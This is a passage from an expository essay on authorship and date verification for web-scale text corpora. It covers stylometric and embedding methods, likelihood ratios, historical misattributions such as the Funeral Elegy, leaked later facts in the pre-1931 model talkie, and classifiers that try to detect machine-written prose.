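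The third case concerns a Latin letter in which Dante apparently dedicates the *Paradiso* to Cangrande della Scala, the ruler of Verona, and explains how to read it. Scholars have argued about the letter for two centuries, and some accept the dedication but not the commentary that follows. In *The Epistle to Cangrande through the Lens of Computational Authorship Verification*, Corbara, Moreo and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each part. For the dedication, they used Dante's 12 other letters and 282 letters by his near contemporaries. For the commentary, they had only two treatises by Dante and 28 texts by others. Both classifiers rejected Dante as the author, putting the probability that he wrote the dedication at 0.24 and the commentary at 0.39.

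Corbara and colleagues then withheld each text of known authorship in turn and ran the classifiers on it. Their scores imply that the first classifier attributed 11 of Dante's 12 letters to him and none of the other 282. The second missed *Monarchia*, one of the two treatises certainly by Dante, and attributed two texts by other people to him, so its result for the commentary is very weak evidence. More comparison texts would help, and Leocata, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) gathered 330 for *The Questio de aqua et terra*, their study of another treatise that may not be Dante's.

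### Language models as judges

A curator could also show a chatbot two texts and ask whether one person wrote both. Most published tests of this used models from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones are probably more accurate than those tests found.

In July and August 2024, Schmidt and colleagues also tested their four chatbots on verification, using 660 pairs of 500-word passages from the Latin sermons. Half the pairs had a single author. GPT-4o did best, with 80% correct when prompted to consider style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 72%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large did little better than chance. When Claude answered that a pair had one author, it was right 98% of the time, but it identified only 45% of the same-author pairs.

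The two better models relied heavily on subject matter, even when instructed to ignore it. They also gave too much weight to differences in rhetorical style. GPT-4o attributed two sermons by Caesarius of Arles to different authors because one used long, balanced sentences and the other used short questions and answers, though a preacher can easily do both. GPT-4o did slightly worse when given a specialist's list of features to look for.

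A similar list helped a great deal in English. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick the author of a blog post from ten candidates. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 87% when the prompt mentioned features such as punctuation, rare words and typing errors, and it reached 63% with 20 candidates. The ten-candidate figures rest on only about 30 answers each, and the model may have seen some of the blogs in training, since they dated from 2004 or earlier. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) addressed that problem by including posts written after the models' training data ended. In its verification tests, GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek were the most reliable.

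Memory matters even more when the prompt gives no candidates. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) gave three small open models 400-word passages from ten popular books and asked who wrote them. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, identified Austen and Dickens correctly every time. For Tobias Smollett's three novels, it was right between 10% and 29% of the time, and it usually named someone else rather than answering that it did not know. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* collects reports of newer models identifying who wrote unpublished text. Memory of the passage can't explain those results, but the article describes the evidence as anecdotal.

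*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text when given an example of the style to follow. This worked substantially better for verification than asking models of similar size for an answer, so questions may not be the best way to use a language model.

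Searching a large collection for an author's other work remains difficult. *AuthBench* (2026) tested 50 models in several languages, without training them for the task. The best model put a text by the right author among its first five results only about 26% of the time. The best models for searching were not the best for verification, so a curator should test a model on the task it will be used for.

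### The likelihood ratio

Forensic linguists increasingly prefer to report how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of giving a yes or no. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(evidence if the named author wrote the text) / P(evidence if someone else wrote it)

The ratio supports the named author if it is above 1 and someone else if it is below 1. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the updated odds, as in Mosteller and Wallace's study of the *Federalist*. They calculated the denominator for Madison alone, whereas a forensic linguist calculates it for everyone else who might have written the text.

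In tests, for example, Unmasking returned "same author" for 19 of 20 true pairings (95%) and 8 of 189 false ones (4.2%), so that result has a likelihood ratio of about 22. If a curator gets it for a byline in a reputable magazine, where the prior odds were 99 to 1 in favour of the byline, the odds rise to about 2,200 to 1. On a site like the revived TUAW, where the prior odds might be 1 to 99, the same result leaves only about an 18% probability that the byline is correct. In a trial, the expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury, who have heard the other evidence, decide the prior odds.

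The same arithmetic shows that the two results on Dante's letter differ in strength. The first classifier rejected 1 of Dante's 12 letters and all 282 by other people, so a rejection is about 12 times more likely if someone else wrote the text. The second rejected 1 of Dante's 2 texts and 26 of 28 by other people, so a rejection is less than twice as likely if someone else wrote the text. A reader who started at even odds should now put them at about 12 to 1 against Dante for the dedication, but remain close to undecided about the commentary. Even the first ratio is uncertain, because one more mistake among the 12 letters would have halved it.

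Claude's answers on the Latin sermons were similarly lopsided. Claude was about 50 times more likely to answer "same author" when the texts shared an author than when they didn't, but only 1.8 times more likely to answer "different authors" when the authors were different. A curator looking for false bylines would learn almost nothing from a "different authors" answer.

The ratio can change a great deal depending on who "someone else" is. Corbara and colleagues compared Dante with ordinary letter writers of his time. A forger imitating Dante would presumably score closer to him than those writers did, so comparing Dante with a forger would give a different ratio.

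A method that reports likelihood ratios needs a test that penalises false confidence. The standard one is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced in 2006 for recognising speakers by voice. The tester runs the method on pairs of texts with known answers and calculates

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

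A perfect method has a Cllr of 0. One that always gives LR = 1 provides no information and scores exactly 1, and a misleading method can score higher. Suppose a method is tested on ten same-author and ten different-author pairs and gets one of the different-author pairs wrong. If its LR is 15 for every pair it classifies as same-author and 1/15 for every other pair, its Cllr is 0.29. If the LRs are 1,000 and 1/1,000 instead, its Cllr is 0.50. Both versions get 19 of 20 pairs right, but the second scores worse because the LR for its one error is much more extreme.

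### Error rates in court and the "Funeral Elegy"

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to be used as evidence. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and extended it beyond scientific experts in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists what judges consider: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it.

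*Daubert* sets no maximum error rate. The harder problem for an authorship expert is showing that a measured rate applies to the case at hand. Unmasking wrongly accepted 4.2% of false pairings among long nineteenth-century books, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform on a 200-word threatening email. An expert would need tests on emails of about that length, by people of similar background, with separate rates for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an author. A curator needs the same two rates, measured on texts like those in the corpus.

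Without them, scholars can credit a text to the wrong author, as happened with "A Funeral Elegy." A London printer published the poem under the initials W. S. in 1612, in memory of William Peter, a murdered Devon gentleman. Donald Foster, an American literary scholar, examined it in a 1989 book and by the mid-1990s was arguing firmly that Shakespeare wrote it, partly because it shared many rare words with Shakespeare's plays, which he had collected in a database. The claim reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and three major American editions of Shakespeare printed the poem. In 2002 Gilles Monsarrat showed that it matched the work of the playwright John Ford much more closely, and Foster conceded.

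Foster had found real resemblances to Shakespeare, but the case depended on how often another poet of the time would show them too, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The initials W. S. had encouraged readers to look for a poet with those initials, which Ford did not have. Rare words were also poor evidence because, as Kestemont and colleagues point out, imitators and followers pick them up easily. Ford was a younger writer who knew Shakespeare's work well.

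Ward Elliott and Robert Valenza had good reason to be sceptical. They had measured how much Shakespeare's accepted work varied on dozens of features, and found that the elegy fell outside his range too often. They looked for evidence against his authorship as well as for it. Much the same logic makes a rejection by the line-up more trustworthy than an acceptance.

### Whether people still have a stable style

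All these methods assume that each person writes in a distinctive way, consistently across texts. Linguists call this personal variety of a language an idiolect. Idiolects are only approximately stable. Mikros describes a theory by the linguist Andrea Nini in which an idiolect consists of the chunks of language that a person produces automatically, from parts of words to whole phrases. This set changes over a lifetime as some chunks become habits and others fade.

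Language models cause a different problem, because the words may no longer come from the writer's habits. Mikros argues that it is increasingly hard to assume that one person wrote any given document without machine help. By default, models produce standardised prose with few of the irregularities that identify a human author. If two journalists have the same chatbot polish their articles, their styles may converge, and either journalist's new articles may stop matching their earlier work. A verification method could then reject a byline even though the named person reported the story and drafted every paragraph.

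Deliberate imitation seems to be a smaller threat so far. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found what its title states. But ordinary editing can contaminate the reference samples as well as the disputed text. If a columnist has edited with ChatGPT since 2023, a profile built from recent columns describes the columnist and the model together, and a fully synthetic column might match it quite well. Curators can avoid this by building profiles only from pages that Common Crawl archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those samples get older every year, though, and the writer's habits may have changed since.

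## Checking bylines and dates across a whole corpus

Comparing each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents with every other would involve about 47 quintillion pairs. General Imposters repeats each comparison 100 times, so it is infeasible at that scale. Curators need a method that requires less computation and far less text per author.

### Too little text under each name

The collection behind *AuthBench* gives an idea of how much text authors leave on the web. It holds 428,150 documents by 153,825 people, an average of 2.78 each, and only 1.7% of the documents exceed 500 tokens. *AuthBench* limited the number of documents per author and split very long ones, so a raw crawl would contain more prolific writers. Even so, unmasking, which needed at least 19,000 words of each book, would be useless for nearly all of these people.

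A byline doesn't always identify one author. A corpus may contain articles by several people called David Smith, and a style profile that pools them will fit none of them well. Whole offices share bylines such as "admin" and "staff writer". Other people write under two or three names, and a program that groups texts by byline treats each name as a different author.

Measuring style can't determine whether ghostwritten text counts as misattributed. Suppose several aides write a senator's newspaper columns in turn. A good program would find several styles under the senator's name and could flag most of the columns, although the senator approved every one. Christina Warren never agreed to the new articles under her name on the revived TUAW site, but the styles in both cases may look equally inconsistent. A curator therefore has to decide in advance whether to count both as misattributed.

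### Style embeddings

Style embeddings scale best. A style embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a language model trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author. The model processes each document once, and computers can then compare the lists very quickly.

Developers train these models on pairs of texts. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, describes how LUAR, a widely used model, learned from Reddit posts, with two texts by the same author counted as a match and two by different authors as a mismatch. A model trained this way can learn topics instead of style, since someone who posts about fishing today will probably post about fishing tomorrow. For this reason, every match used to train another model, CISR, paired texts on different topics.

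Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, took this further. They collected two documents from each of 197,559 authors, choosing the pair least alike in subject and dropping authors whose two documents were still too similar. They also trained on batches of documents that resembled one another but came from different people, so that matching by topic would give wrong answers. For each document, training reduces this quantity:

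loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the document and the other document by the same author, each s₋ is its similarity to a document by someone else, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the most similar wrong documents count. Suppose τ is 1, the true match scores 2, and two wrong documents score 1 and 0. The loss is then 0.41. If training moves the scores to 3, 0 and −1, the loss falls to 0.07.

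Agarwal and colleagues tested their system on writing collected for HIATUS, a US intelligence research programme. The system had to match documents by the same person in a pool of tens of thousands of authors, for example instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news item about an earthquake. Searching by subject put the right author in the first eight results less than 1% of the time. LUAR did so 7% of the time on longer documents (typically about 580 words) and 18% on shorter ones (about 200 words). Their new embeddings did so 42% of the time on the longer documents and 60% on the shorter ones.

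A slower model then processed each of the top 100 results together with its query, which raised the figures to 48% and 68%. Doing this for the whole pool would have taken too much computation. With 10,000 queries and 50,000 candidates, embedding every text takes 60,000 passes, while processing every query with every candidate takes 500 million. Limiting the slower model to the top 100 candidates per query reduces that to one million.

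These results are impressive for such a hard test, but the pool in the test always contains another document by the right author, which may not be true of a web corpus. Surprisingly, the shorter documents gave the better results, so the two test sets probably differ in more than length.

In *AuthBench*, the best model overall searched 21,808 candidates and placed a text by the right author in its first five results only about a quarter of the time. As expected, longer documents were easier, with a best result of 54% for those above 500 tokens and 19% for those of ten or fewer. Genre mattered even more, with a best result of 84% for research papers and 9% for media reviews. Research papers may be easy partly because academics stick to their subjects. Training the models for the task would probably raise all these figures.

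A verifier that performs well on pairs can still produce many false matches in a search of a large corpus. The best verifier in *AuthBench* had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 7.6% of different-author pairs and wrongly rejected the same share of same-author pairs. A curator who used that threshold to compare one text with 21,808 candidates should expect roughly 1,650 false matches. The false-match rate could be higher within one language, because the pool mixes ten languages and texts in different languages are easy to tell apart.

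Curators will usually do better to start from the byline than to search the whole corpus for an author. If a name has 20 articles, a program can average their embeddings and list the articles furthest from the average. But *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six embedding models on two reviews from each of 2,114 authors and found that some authors' two reviews looked as far apart as reviews by different people. It recommends excluding such authors from work on imitating individual styles. A curator can't exclude them, so an outlying article is only a reason to look more closely.

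### A new writer under an old name

A site can change writers without changing its name or its bylines. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for such changes in Common Crawl. They ran the Binoculars detector, which gives lower scores to more machine-like text, on 34,172 sites that each had at least four pages dated before ChatGPT's launch and at least four dated after it. They counted a site as shifted only if at least three quarters of its later pages looked more machine-like than at least three quarters of its earlier ones.

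The test found 4,774 such sites, or 14%. He and Govindan then shuffled the dates among each site's pages 200 times, and on average 334 sites met the same condition. Chance could therefore account for about 7% of the shifted sites.

Shuffling rules out coincidence, but a site might also have shifted because it hired new people, changed its subject or started writing to a template. Running the same test around January 2019, when no chatbot could have been responsible, would show how many sites shift anyway. Other errors make the count too low. Binoculars misses much of the text from the newest models. The program that dates the pages looks for the last modification, so a 2015 article corrected in 2024 can end up among the later pages and make the difference between earlier and later pages look smaller.

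The test also does not identify who wrote a text. On employeebenefitscenter.net, the author's name and the topics stayed the same, but the later posts are more formulaic and their median length fell from 474 words to 373. The named author may have started using a chatbot, or someone else may now be publishing under the name. In the first case, the byline is arguably still correct, though the text is synthetic. A style embedding could confirm that the writing changed, but it could not distinguish between these explanations either.

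Invented authors can be harder to catch by style, because the style may not change from one article to the next. He and Govindan found 18 sites that sent their advertising income to the same account. Each covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single fictitious person with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. If one model wrote everything on a site from similar prompts, its articles could well match one another better than a real journalist's do. A verification program would then confirm that the articles share an author, which is true in the sense that one model wrote them, but this wouldn't show that the named person is invented.

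The post counts and the shared advertising account are better evidence than the prose. The sites carried between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and a person writing one a day would need 72 years to reach the higher number. Agarwal and colleagues dropped authors with more than 50 documents from their training data, partly to keep out bots. That rule would be far too crude for deleting text, since a newspaper reporter passes 50 articles within months. But a curator can easily count posts per byline across a whole corpus to get a short list of names to investigate. The shared advertising account is stronger evidence than the counts, though only a curator who still has the HTML can see it.

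### How later text reached talkie

Wrong dates are easiest to study in models meant to be trained only on text from before a certain year, because the errors show up as later facts in the models' output. The best-known example is talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

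Levine and colleagues describe two main ways that later text gets into a historical corpus: a modern document may carry the wrong date, or an old book may include a modern introduction or footnotes. The second is easy to miss because the catalogue date is right for nearly all of the book's text. They also ran into a problem with transcription, because modern AI systems read scanned pages more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts that were never on the page.

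Their filter for anachronistic word sequences scored each document as a whole. A three-page introduction may contain too few anachronistic phrases for the filter to flag a 400-page book. If the filter does flag the book, the curator loses 397 good pages. Scoring passages separately would let the curator remove only the introduction.

The filter let through more than facts about the postwar order. When someone asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues also found that the final model had learned some details of the Second World War. They are working on better classifiers.

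*A Language Model from 1913* measured the leak by asking talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then checked whether each answer contained correct information that was not already in the question. The chat version of talkie passed on 0.9% of the events, or about nine, and the base version on 0.3%. When a correct answer also had to include the right year, both scored 0.0%.

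A low score on events after the cutoff can mean that the corpus is clean or that the model recalls few events from any period. The base version passed the test for only 8.8% of events from before its cutoff, so it would probably also miss most later events that had leaked into the corpus. The chat version is a better test because it passed for 53.3%. But Levine and colleagues used Claude models to train it for conversation, so some of its knowledge of later events could have come from those models instead of from misdated documents.

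*A Language Model from 1913* traced two leaks in its model to likely sources, both involving a cataloguing convention in which the date field for a journal or other series may give the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a volume describing the new republic of Czechoslovakia, declared in 1918, was dated 1882. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* started in 1789, and one of its volumes mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The simpler remedy is to hold back every series until someone has dated its volumes individually, though a better classifier might catch such volumes one by one.

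None of this shows how many documents in talkie's corpus are misdated. Levine and colleagues had not published the corpus when they released the model, though Levine said they would try to share the data or at least scripts to reproduce it. Until they do, outsiders can test only what the model recalls, and they can't infer the number of misdated documents from that, because one misdated volume of a long series can leak many facts or none.

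Such errors matter for modern text too. Kocur describes ChronoGPT, a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its makers trained each model only on text available by its date so that tests of forecasting would be fair. Because the models are a year apart, a web page dated one year too early can do the same harm as the misdated Federal Reserve minutes.

### Estimating a date from the wording

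Anachronisms can't date a page that mentions no recent events, so researchers have also tried to date texts by their language.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a method can detect. A medical textbook from 1888 calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern language model wrote "primary driver". That phrase was rare before 1960, but a search for anachronistic words would miss it because both words existed in 1888.

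Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier on 66,000 passages published between 1700 and 2020, with 2,000 from each decade. It assigns a probability to each ten-year period instead of predicting a single year. In training, each correct answer was a bell curve around the true date with a standard deviation of 15 years, so near misses were penalised only slightly. No author appeared in both the training and the test passages, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising individual writers. On passages from 1831 to 1930, its error was 16.7 years, by a measure that also penalises overly spread-out estimates.

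A date classifier's estimate can't show on its own that a passage is misdated, so researchers compare it with the classifier's estimates for authentic passages of similar length from within ten years of the claimed date. Suppose the classifier dates a passage labeled 1880 to 1907. That result is unremarkable if 30% of the authentic passages are also dated at least 27 years too late, but the passage deserves a closer look if only 1% are. In a corpus of ten million correctly dated passages, though, a 1% cutoff would still flag 100,000 of them.

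A method with an error this large can still separate Victorian prose from a modern introduction, but it can't tell whether a web page dates from 2021 or 2024, before or after ChatGPT's release. An early crawl date is much better evidence that a page predates ChatGPT.

A plausible date from a classifier is weak evidence that a text is old and no evidence that a person wrote it, because a language model trained on period prose can fairly easily produce text that the classifier misdates. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, and an earlier dating classifier placed most of the results around the present. After they trained the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 examples from the period, the classifier's dates for its output were almost the same as for the real books.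 In a separate test, experts who saw four answers to a question picked the genuine period text 56% of the time and the imitation by a trained version of GPT-4o-mini 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues had trained the versions in this test on only about 200 period passages each.

### How common misattribution is

Nobody appears to have measured what share of documents in a general pretraining corpus carry the wrong author or date. The known cases come from journalists, people who found their names on unfamiliar articles, and researchers whose models reproduced information they shouldn't have. These cases show that misattribution happens but give almost no indication of how often.

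He and Govindan discarded 2.5% of pages because the extracted date was clearly wrong, either later than the crawl or taken from a copyright notice. This by-product of their work is the closest thing to an error rate for dates. Some of those errors came from the extraction program rather than the publisher, and the check misses dates that are wrong but plausible.

Benchmarks such as *AuthBench* treat the byline or account name on a text as its true author. If a ghostwriter wrote one of a politician's two columns, a model that correctly attributes them to different writers is marked wrong.

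Researchers could improve on this with a modest study. They could draw 1,000 documents with bylines at random from a corpus, then check the names and dates against archived pages, publishers' records and, where possible, with the authors themselves. If 2% were misattributed, the margin of error would be a little under one percentage point. The main difficulty would be documents whose names or dates nobody could verify, and there might be a great many on the open web.

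## Recognising machine prose by its style features

Researchers have also applied stylometry to language models by treating the model as the author. Samples are easier to get than for a historical author such as Paul, because anyone can generate thousands from a model on a chosen subject and at a chosen length. However, a model's style is less settled than a person's. It changes with the prompt, and the developer may replace the model within months. The task is also much broader than deciding between Hamilton and Madison, since a program that recognises synthetic text has to distinguish the model's writing from everyone else's.

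### Features and decision trees

Most of the features are familiar from work on human authors:

| Feature | What a program counts |
|---|---|
| Word sequences | Single words, pairs and triples, often reduced to dictionary form ("went" becomes "go") |
| Character sequences | Every string of, say, three to five characters |
| Grammar tags | Nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, singly and in sequence |
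| Sentence length | Average words per sentence, and how much this varies |
| Punctuation | Commas, full stops, dashes and so on |
| Vocabulary range | Type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) and entropy (how evenly the text spreads its use of words) |

Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct word's share of the text. "The cat the dog" has three distinct words out of four, so its type-token ratio is 0.75 and its entropy is 1.5 bits. If all four words were different, the ratio would be 1 and the entropy would be 2 bits.

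A classifier then combines the features. One common kind is the decision tree, which sorts texts by a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the training set has 50 human and 50 synthetic texts. The training program tries every feature and cut-off, and keeps the question that leaves the least mixed groups. It can measure mixing by Gini impurity, which is 1 − (*h*² + *s*²), where *h* and *s* are the human and synthetic shares of a group. Before the first split, the impurity is 0.5. If the question "More than five numerals?" puts 40 human and 10 synthetic texts in one group, and 10 human and 40 synthetic texts in the other, impurity falls to 0.32 in both. The program then finds the best question for each of the two groups, and so on.

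A single tree is crude, so many researchers use boosted trees, where each new small tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree raises or lowers a text's score. If three trees contribute +0.8, −0.3 and +0.9, the total is 1.4, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−1.4) converts to an 80% probability that the text is synthetic. Unlike Delta, trees can also use combinations of features. For example, a tree can raise the score for short sentences only in texts with few names and dates.

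### Ten sentences in the style of Wikipedia

The best-known test of this approach on short texts is by Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*. They took the openings of 2,424 Wikipedia articles, each about ten sentences long, and asked six models to describe the same subjects in ten sentences, given only each subject's name. One prompt asked for a plain description and another for something like a Wikipedia page. Average text length ranged from 144 to 249 tokens, counting punctuation, across Wikipedia and the six models.

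The classifiers were a single decision tree and boosted trees, tested with two sets of features: 196 ready-made measures from a program called StyloMetrix, and 3,000 frequencies of words, grammar tags and grammatical relations. The first two columns of results give the range of accuracy for choosing between two sources, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for choosing among all seven sources, where guessing would score 0 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

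| Classifier | Wikipedia or a model | One model or another | All seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 80–96% | 53–93% | not tested |
| Boosted trees, StyloMetrix | 94–99% | 77–99% | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees, frequencies | 98–100% | 79–100% | 0.87 |

With boosted trees, GPT-4 was the hardest model to tell from Wikipedia. Orca and LLaMA 2 were the hardest to tell from each other. In the seven-way test with frequencies, the classifier attributed about 2% of the real Wikipedia texts to a model.

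Przystalski and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that produced it. Wikipedia's openings had more dates and proper names than GPT-4's. GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite", and its grammatical patterns varied less from text to text, perhaps because many people wrote the Wikipedia samples. These are plausible marks of machine style, at least in encyclopedia entries.

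Other features came from how software had handled the text. LLaMA 2 often produced double spaces or a space at the start of a paragraph, while the researchers had removed double spaces, brackets and semicolons from the Wikipedia articles. They therefore left punctuation out of the frequency set, and also left out the stray spaces when comparing two sources. The StyloMetrix set kept its punctuation counts, so some of its accuracy may reflect the cleaning.

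Five of the six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Orca and Falcon) date from 2023 or earlier, and LLaMA 3 dates from April 2024. The results still matter for pages that Common Crawl archived in those years, but they are weak evidence about a page written in 2026. Stronger models may also be harder to detect when the classifier hasn't been trained on them. When the researchers trained it on five models and tested it on the sixth, it caught more than 99% of the texts from each of the four weaker models, but 94% of LLaMA 3's and 88% of GPT-4's.

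### Other genres and newer models

Changing the genre hurt performance far more. AuTexTification, a 2023 competition, gave entrants tweets, how-to articles and legal documents for training, then tested them on news and reviews. It scored them by F1, which is 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*) for precision *P* and sensitivity *S*, averaged over the human and synthetic classes. Random guessing scores about 0.5. Przystalski and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on this data and scored 0.48 with StyloMetrix and 0.54 with frequencies. A simple baseline had scored 0.66 and the winner 0.81.

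In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) give a reason to doubt that the choice of features was the only problem. They rebuilt another system from the same competition and added 26 features that describe a whole document, covering vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, repetition and punctuation. When the system used only features of this kind, its English score rose from 0.41 to 0.43. That is still lower than a coin toss would score, which can happen when a classifier puts most texts in one class. The gain was also no larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

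Predictability, or how well a language model guesses each next word, gave the rebuilt system much better evidence, and scored 0.89 in English on its own. When Skurla and colleagues scrambled the predictability scores in their final system, F1 fell by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.035 when they scrambled vocabulary range, the most useful group of new features. The competition's texts came from BLOOM and GPT-3 models, which are even older than those Przystalski and colleagues used, so the exact figures are dated. But text from weak models ought to be easy to recognise by style, and the style features still failed on unfamiliar genres.

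Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found the same pattern with 30 features and larger collections. Their best classifier had an F1 of 97 out of 100 for the synthetic class on essays, news and fiction from the 2025 PAN competition, but it wrongly flagged 6% of the human texts. Classifiers trained on PAN scored only 67 to 77 on COLING, a more varied collection. Flagging every COLING test document as synthetic would have scored about 77.

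How often classifiers missed text from newer models varied with both the classifier and the model. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of the texts from GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. On a third collection, averaging four classifiers trained on PAN raised F1 from 64 to 95. That gain is surprisingly large, and I would be wary of relying on it until someone replicates it.

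Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They found that two features, vocabulary range and entropy, separated human from synthetic text fairly consistently across eight models and five kinds of writing. A simple classifier using 14 features was right 92% of the time overall. But a consistent difference between averages can still be too small to classify single documents well, and the classifier was right only 79% of the time for GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4-mini and 82% for Gemini 3 Flash, where guessing would get 50%.

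When Shan and colleagues had three models edit human texts, the edited versions stayed close to the originals on most features. The classifier distinguished edited text from fully synthetic text with an AUROC of 0.98, but from unedited human text with an AUROC of only 0.80. A curator using these features would often mistake a model-edited column, like the one by "Ervin B. Hoskins", for ordinary human writing.

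### Learning the dataset instead of the author

A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of text it trains on, and style may not be the easiest difference to find. Tasnim and Khondoker (2026), in *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling*, reported 81% accuracy on a balanced public dataset for a boosted-tree classifier whose most important feature was word count.

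Word count is hardly a feature of style, because whoever builds a dataset largely decides how long the synthetic texts will be, through the prompt or a cap on the output. If the human articles in a dataset all exceed 500 words and the synthetic ones all stop at 300, a 400-word threshold separates them perfectly. On Common Crawl, the same threshold would flag every human-written page under 400 words.

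Dividing every count by text length doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep recurring while new ones appear less often. In the PAN data, synthetic texts had a higher average ratio than human texts (0.59 against 0.56), but they were also about 120 words shorter. In the COLING data, human texts had the higher ratio (0.63 against 0.61). Shan and colleagues found that vocabulary range stayed informative after they controlled for length, so it isn't only an artefact of length, but a curator can't assume that synthetic texts will differ from human ones in the same direction in every collection.

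Formatting can mislead a classifier just as badly. The number of paragraphs was the most important feature for the COLING classifier that Pudasaini and colleagues examined most closely. The median was one paragraph for both the synthetic texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged, and 17 for the human texts it correctly passed. On the web, the number of paragraphs depends partly on the program that extracts text from the HTML, so switching programs could change which pages the classifier flags even if their words stay the same.

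In their test of 10,000 documents, the classifier caught 6,141 of the 6,280 synthetic ones but also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones. Its false-positive rate was 74%, even though its F1 was about 80. F1 for the synthetic class ignores how many human texts a classifier correctly leaves alone, so a program that flags nearly everything can score well when most of the test documents are synthetic.

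### Mathematical proofs as a stricter test

Researchers can remove many of these shortcuts by pairing each human text with a synthetic one written for the same place in the same document. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) did this in *SnapJudge* with research papers from 2019 to 2021. They deleted a proof or a paragraph of prose, gave a model the rest of the paper, and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style, so the two versions share a subject and notation. Przystalski and colleagues had given their models only a title, which left much more room for differences in content.

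Huang and colleagues trained three simple classifiers in addition to their own detectors, and set each threshold to flag 0.1% of human passages. The table shows the share of synthetic passages each one caught, averaged over five leading models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. LaTeX is the code mathematicians use to typeset papers.

| What the classifier used | Proofs, LaTeX | Proofs, text from PDF | Prose, LaTeX | Prose, text from PDF |
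|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, punctuation and symbols, vocabulary richness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Strings of 3–5 characters | 10.0% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 23.8% |
| Words and word pairs | 30.8% | 23.8% | 35.9% | 24.7% |

The best result on proofs, 30.8%, came from a classifier that counted words and word pairs in LaTeX code. It weighted the counts by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many documents, including the function words that Mosteller and Wallace relied on. The classifier that used more traditional measures of style caught essentially nothing. When Huang and colleagues removed all the mathematical symbols and retrained the classifiers, the results on proofs fell by only about 2%, so the classifiers had been relying on the wording around the formulas.

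These figures look far worse than the 98% for GPT-4 and Wikipedia, but the two tests measured different things. A classifier can reach 98% accuracy on a balanced set with a false-positive rate of 1% or 2%, while Huang and colleagues allowed only 0.1%. They also used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and can't combine them as trees do, so boosted trees might have caught more.

Detection also depended on which model wrote the text. On prose, the word classifier caught 73% of GPT-4.1's passages but only 16% of Claude Sonnet 5's. It caught 58% of proofs by ten open models, while a detector that Huang and colleagues built from a large language model caught 94% from the same LaTeX code. Synthetic proofs therefore carry recognisable traces, but simple counts miss most of them.

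### Which model wrote the text

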